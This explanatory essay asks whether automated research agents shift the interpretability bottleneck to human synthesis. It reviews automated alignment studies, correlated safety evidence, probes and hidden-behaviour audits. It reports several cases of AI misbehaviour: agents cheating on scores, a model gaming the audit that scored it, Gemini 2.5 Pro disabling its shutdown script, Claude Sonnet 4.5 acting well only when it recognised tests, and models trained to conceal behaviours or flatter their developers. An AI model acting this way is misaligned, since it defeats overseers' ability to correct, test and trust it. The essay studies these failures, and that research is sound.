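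Wen and colleagues write that if taste means only choosing directions that turn out well, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity." Anthropic adds that enough cheap experiments might make up for missing taste, and that the bottleneck could then move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that if machines could propose their own directions, this would remove the only meaningful role people had in the study. This understates their role, because they also chose a problem with an objective score, built the datasets and found the cheating.

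### A second study, with less variety

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, applied the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken belief. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sharing the results.

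The scoring was stricter than in April. Each method's overall score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfection that it closed. With three benchmarks, a method that closed 40% of the gap on each would score 40%, but one that closed 90% on two and nothing on the third would score zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

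The agents proposed very similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained models on comparisons between better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues also had proposals from experienced safety researchers for seven kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method still beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

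The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and never saw a result, so they could not use results to improve their proposals. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were all equally good, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above their true level. The agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the researchers' figure is an average over their proposals. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

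Chen and colleagues also tested taste more directly by comparing 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given an idea had to try it first, but could then improve or abandon it. Both sets of runs did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, and runs with more varied ideas did not score higher.

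That seems to contradict the April result, in which variety helped a great deal. One explanation is that the August agents began by reading a survey of the literature on well-studied problems. Earlier researchers had already found which approaches work, so having every agent start from the same approach did little harm. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in one run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This fits the explanation, though a single run proves little. The agents also changed approach when another scored better, as they did for jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safety training), so a reliable score can correct a poor first choice.

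The follow-up also had more success with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5, working on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had been improving its results on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

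In both studies, people had designed the scores before the agents started. For instance, they had to decide which benchmarks together captured sycophancy and inspect examples from each. Human taste may have mattered less for choosing methods because people had already used so much of it in designing the tests.

### What volume can and cannot replace

Suppose agents propose 1,000 hypotheses about how a model works and 1% of them are true. An automatic check passes all ten true hypotheses, but it also passes 5% of the 990 false ones, about 50, so only 17% of the hypotheses that pass are true. If the agents had better taste and 5% of their hypotheses were true, the check would pass 50 true ones and about 48 false ones, and 51% of those that pass would be true.

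In general, if a share p of the hypotheses is true and the check passes a share f of the false ones, the share of survivors that are true is

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

| True at the start | Check passes 5% of false ones | Passes 1% | Passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |

A check that passes a fifth as many false hypotheses helps about as much as taste that makes true hypotheses five times as common. With a good enough check, a laboratory with poor taste mainly needs more computing to test more hypotheses. Testing more hypotheses doesn't by itself change any figure in the table. With 100,000 hypotheses instead of 1,000, the laboratory gets 1,000 true survivors and almost 5,000 false ones.

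The people or agents doing the synthesis must then examine the surviving hypotheses. If an expert needs a day for each, finding ten true hypotheses takes about 60 days when 1% of the initial hypotheses are true and about 20 days when 5% are. Several experts could divide the work, but a laboratory with only one expert would make its bottleneck worse by adding agents.

Running another check removes more false hypotheses only if the two checks fail for different reasons. A second, independent check that also passes 5% of false hypotheses would leave two or three of the 50, and 80% of the survivors would be true. But if half of the 50 passed because of a flaw in the sparse autoencoder that both checks use, that half would pass again, and only about 28% of the survivors would be true. The laboratory might still believe it had reached 80%, since every survivor had passed both checks.

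The calculation also assumes that the agents will propose the true hypothesis. If every copy sticks to the approaches that dominate the literature, a thousand copies may never suggest a kind of explanation nobody has published. Chen and colleagues tried to counter this by having a model reject methods that weren't novel enough. The agents then found methods that scored at least as well as before on the benchmarks. In open-ended audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

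### Scores for a synthesis

Interpretability has no single score for synthesis comparable to those in these studies. Scores for labels apply to one feature at a time, and scores for groups of features stayed high even when the groups missed the mechanism for addition. Proofs of a network's accuracy are a much stricter test, but so far they exist only for tiny networks. Researchers can score pooled auditors when they have implanted the hidden goal themselves, but an ordinary model has no implanted goal to score against.

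The most promising score is probably how well a global hypothesis predicts the results of new experiments, such as suppressing the last-digit features in sums that nobody has examined. Agents could easily test thousands of these predictions. But rival hypotheses can share most of their predictions, as Mechanist's theory of belief and the copying explanation did, so somebody still has to think of an experiment that distinguishes them.

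A laboratory could estimate how often its check passes false hypotheses by applying the check to networks whose workings are known, or by mixing in deliberately false hypotheses. This would show which column of the table applies to the laboratory. The estimate would be too low if the agents' own false hypotheses were more convincing than the planted ones, which is likely if the agents had been revising their hypotheses to pass the check.

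Bowkis and colleagues propose a score for summarising a body of research. An agent writes a small number of new papers meant to capture what the original papers established. A separate agent then reads only the new papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions give the summary a higher score. Adapted to interpretability, the score could penalise a merged account for leaving out an important detail, such as the feature for dates after a model's training ended, as long as one of the conclusions to be predicted depended on it. But the score doesn't measure whether the original papers were right, so a summary that repeats their shared mistakes would score well.

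Theory might supply better filters. *Resolution fka Sequent*, a forum post announcing a research organisation that brings together people from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, argues that a principled approach helps identify promising automated research directions. It compares the value of one proof to that of a thousand experiments. That may be right where a proof is possible, but someone first has to state the property to be proved, and doing so for a large language model is a considerable part of the problem.

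### When a whole body of evidence shares an error

A laboratory's overall conclusion can be wrong even if every finding behind it passes a sound check. Bowkis and colleagues argue this about safety assessments, meaning estimates of how likely a new model is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. They imagine ten papers by AI agents that each give some evidence against scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but the true risk could be much higher if they all rely on the same assumption about how models behave.

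A shared assumption can greatly weaken the evidence from many papers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper will be reassuring if the model isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. Ten independent reassuring papers lower the probability of scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared assumption is false, in which case they would all be reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and it would stay at about 9% however many more reassuring papers were added.

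Agents could share errors because they have the same weights and training. Using different models would remove only some of the correlation, because the researchers who review the work may share biases and the papers may use the same methods. For example, a thousand agents from ten companies could all study a model through the same sparse autoencoder. If the autoencoder has no feature for something the model does, every report will leave that out. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs won't always expose the problem. Choosing a few key papers makes the correlations easier to trace, but then the assessment depends on the judgement of whoever chose them.

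They expect such errors to be harder to find in agents' research than in people's. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Scientists usually discover their mistakes when later work or practical use goes wrong. With a dangerous model, the first clear sign of an error might come after the model's release.

One commenter on the forum summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted thought the argument overstated the danger of false confidence, because people already know that AI-generated research contains mistakes and will give it less weight. The commenter expected that millions of papers by agents might change people's minds only as much as thousands by humans, and that the main harm would be lost productivity. This is a good objection to the prediction that readers will be misled, but it implies that a large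 number of papers is much weaker evidence than it seems. Readers also have to reduce their trust by about the right amount. In the example above, a reader who trusted each paper half as much but still treated the papers as independent would become far too confident once there were enough of them.

Another participant had tried building an interface that shows which pieces of research share an assumption or a dataset, so that a reader could see which other work would be affected if one of them is wrong. It had not yet proved more useful than the participant's usual way of working with agents. It also can't show dependencies that nobody has noticed. One commenter compared the problem to the models that banks used to price mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlation between defaults using data from years when house prices only rose, and the commenter doubted that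 better ways of combining the same evidence would have revealed the mistake.

A commenter who works on testing physical AI systems argued that people can check more of this work than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds they have left out. An interpretability team could do the same with prompts and behaviours, and agents could fill most of the gaps in parallel. The commenter accepted that this doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence, and that nobody can prove such a list complete.

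## How much synthesis different goals require

Many interpretability projects have narrower goals than the one assumed in the argument for a bottleneck, which is a single account of the whole model. A laboratory might only want to flag certain inputs, or to answer one question about a model before releasing it. The amount of work in each of the three parts of synthesis (forming global hypotheses, choosing what to investigate and reconciling conflicts) depends on the goal, and so does the serial fraction of the project.

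| Goal | Finished when | Global hypotheses | Choices | Conflicts to reconcile | Serial fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag inputs that activate a known feature | Mistakes on new inputs are rare enough | None | What to flag, and how readily | Few | Small |
| Answer one question about a model | One answer has survived its tests | One, or a few rivals | Which leads to follow | Those that affect the answer | Small for "yes", larger for "no" |
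| Rule out unknown dangers | Nothing dangerous could be left unexplained | Many | What to study across the whole model | Any that could hide a danger | Probably large |

The last column is an estimate based on the steps involved.

### Flagging a known feature

Suppose a company wants to know when users ask its model for help with building a weapon. Its researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. They collect some prompts that ask for such help and some that don't, record the activations a that each prompt produces at one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

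score = w · a + b

is high for the first kind of prompt and low for the second. A program then flags every input that scores above a threshold.

The researchers don't need a global hypothesis, because the probe can work well even if they understand nothing else about the model. They do have to choose what counts as help with a weapon and where to set the threshold. For example, if 100 of a million requests are harmful, and the probe catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, somebody has to decide whether catching the 90 is worth about 10,000 false alarms. That single decision takes no longer when the company has a billion requests to check, and any number of reviewers can share the flagged requests. The serial work therefore stays fixed while the parallel work grows, as Gustafson assumed.

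The company doesn't need a million feature labels either. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) report that their team at Google DeepMind expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but the probes mostly didn't. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for are better off building a dataset for it.

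Vague concepts need more judgement. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", while missing strategic deception. Researchers may have to revise their examples each time they find such a failure, which adds serial steps.

### Answering one question

Some questions need only one hypothesis and one test. Nanda's team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown did, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

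Finding a hidden behaviour usually takes more searching. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, writing up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

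With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best of the added tools, in which a helper model writes many varied texts, the audited model continues each one, and the agent gets all the results, raised this to 58.0%. The same technique gave no improvement when the agent had to write the texts itself. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that agents often used a helpful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. So the agents were held back partly by making too few attempts, and a laboratory can easily run more in parallel. However, the gain came mostly on models trained on documents, and it largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

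Extra copies of the agent with the same tools wouldn't always help. One model quietly argued against AI regulation, and the agent never discovered this in 16 runs of ordinary conversation. With an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, the agent succeeded in 88% of runs. The researchers had used this audited model while developing their tools, so that figure may overstate how well the oracle works. Another tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, a separate auditing program. The summaries lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%, but with them the agent identified models that defer to users in 41 runs out of 64, compared with 17 without them. A laboratory could run agents with different tools side by side, combine their lists of guesses, and then have agents test each guess separately.

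A successful audit can require little synthesis. In one audit, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. A tool that made the model write users' messages produced several in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditing agent sent these back to the model as if they came from real users. To find the behaviour, it then only had to compare the enthusiastic replies with the replies to other users.

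These success rates leave out two parts of a real audit. The agent never had to choose between its ten guesses, and it never had to decide that a model had no hidden behaviour, because every model had one. Establishing that a model has no hidden behaviour is much harder than establishing that it has one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects hidden behaviours 58% of the time with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, there is still about a 4.5% chance that the model has one. To lower that chance to 0.1%, the audit would have to catch 99% of hidden behaviours.

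Certainty would require even more synthesis. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, argues that a perfect answer to any question about a model needs proof that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. On that view, to be certain that a model has no hidden objective, a lab would have to understand the whole model.

### Ruling out unknown dangers

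In *Interpretability* (2021), Chris Olah divided safety problems into known and unknown ones, and hoped that auditors would eventually catch problems nobody had anticipated. A probe can't catch these, because someone has to decide what it should look for. Barez and colleagues recommend aiming for complete understanding when the main goal is to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour.

One proposal would make this goal easy to divide into parallel work. In Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) hoped that researchers could one day list all of a model's features and check each one for danger, an approach known as enumerative safety. A million agents could check a million features at once. Merging the results would be trivial, since the model would pass if no agent had found a dangerous feature. The serial fraction would be tiny, so the bottleneck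 argument would fail for the goal that seems to need the most synthesis.

But the list would have to be complete, and sparse autoencoders don't fully reproduce a model's activations. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that the remaining error is going away.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also leaves a problem that better autoencoders wouldn't solve, which is that harmless parts may be dangerous in combination. The forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticises enumerative safety on these grounds. The model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, for example, needs some way of recognising who works at Anthropic and some way of being enthusiastic. Neither is dangerous alone, but together they could hide a model's faults from the people responsible for checking it. A list of features could also make a harmless model look dangerous, because a model that can follow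 a crime novel probably has features for lying, even if it never lies.

Agents could check combinations instead of single features, but a million features form about 500 billion pairs. At a minute per check, a million agents would need almost a year to check every pair and more than 300,000 years to check every set of three. They could skip features that are never active together, but to narrow the search further they would need a hypothesis about which combinations matter. Forming such hypotheses is part of the synthesis that enumerative safety seemed to avoid.

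Connections that never affect the output, like those Ameisen and colleagues found, make such hypotheses harder to form. They can arise because a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections a central issue in moving from explaining one example to explaining the model more broadly. They began studying attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid these connections. The gap between local explanations and a whole account is therefore partly technical, and better methods could narrow it even if researchers' taste did not improve.

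*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three stages: splitting a network into parts, proposing what the parts do, and testing the proposals. It identifies unsolved problems at every stage. An error in the first stage can invalidate work in the other two. If the autoencoder splits the model in the wrong places, agents may have to label and test everything again.

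### Narrower aims and full understanding

Nanda and colleagues have given up complete reverse engineering as their team's main aim. They think it could still work with enough time, but call it "far out of reach" for now. One reason is that models increasingly work through long conversations and use tools, which makes the computation much more complicated. Another is self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts compensate, so the experiment gives a misleading picture of what the disabled part does.

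They would rather pick a problem that matters for safety and find a measurable task that tracks progress on it. Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations linked to being tested. When the team subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The team did this with only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

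The narrow aim limited the number of conflicts the team had to resolve, but some still needed careful thought. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but not all of them made it misbehave more, so the team had to investigate why. They also had to consider whether the misbehaviour was just a side effect of interfering with the activations.

Nanda's team also limits open-ended exploration by aiming to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and usually dropping it if there is no sign that it is. Nanda and colleagues say that exploring without a fixed task needs more "research taste". Narrower aims may therefore also reduce the need for the skill assumed to be scarce in the bottleneck argument, though someone still has to choose tasks that measure the right thing.

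Monitoring also has a lower standard of success. According to the introduction to Rob Wiblin's interview with Nanda, recorded in July 2025, picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help, if other techniques fill in the gaps. That would not be enough to rule out unknown dangers, because a dangerous concept might be among those missed.

Gao wants researchers to keep trying to understand models fully. He argues that researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone which of several hypotheses is true, for instance when a model may be scheming, and that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works. He compares this to debugging software, where a programmer can print a few values at a time and slowly piece together a picture, or use a debugger and see many wrong assumptions at once. If he is right, a full account could save some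 synthesis later, because researchers would start each new question about the model with a better understanding of it.

Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. One test replaces a model's real activations with activations predicted from the written explanations of its features. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well as before. This test comes closer to scoring a whole account than scores for single labels do. But he says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. Agents can't use such a test to find small improvements, so for now they would have to work with weaker ones.

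Gao's best evidence that full understanding may become easier comes from models trained to have few connections. A circuit identified in 2022 for completing sentences about Mary and John used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. In the sparser models, Gao's team found circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity that used about half a dozen channels and neurons. He says a person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day. Fewer connections should mean fewer combinations to check and fewer rival explanations. However, the team trained these models from scratch, and randomly chosen parts of them are much harder to interpret than the parts in the selected circuits.

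The next steps Gao describes are partly sequential. He hopes to produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and thinks studying it would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Many agents could study different parts of the interpretable GPT-1 at once, but they could only apply the lessons to GPT-2 afterward. He also lists several other approaches that teams could pursue in parallel, and one of them might make this sequence unnecessary.

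A mathematician commenting on the essay asks whether researchers might find a correct explanation for every region of the data but no single explanation that covers all of it. In that case, a laboratory could explain every input it had collected without having one account of the model. Its agents could work on the regions in parallel, but they would also have to find where each explanation stops being valid. The laboratory would have difficulty with inputs unlike those it had collected, where unknown dangers are probably most likely to appear.
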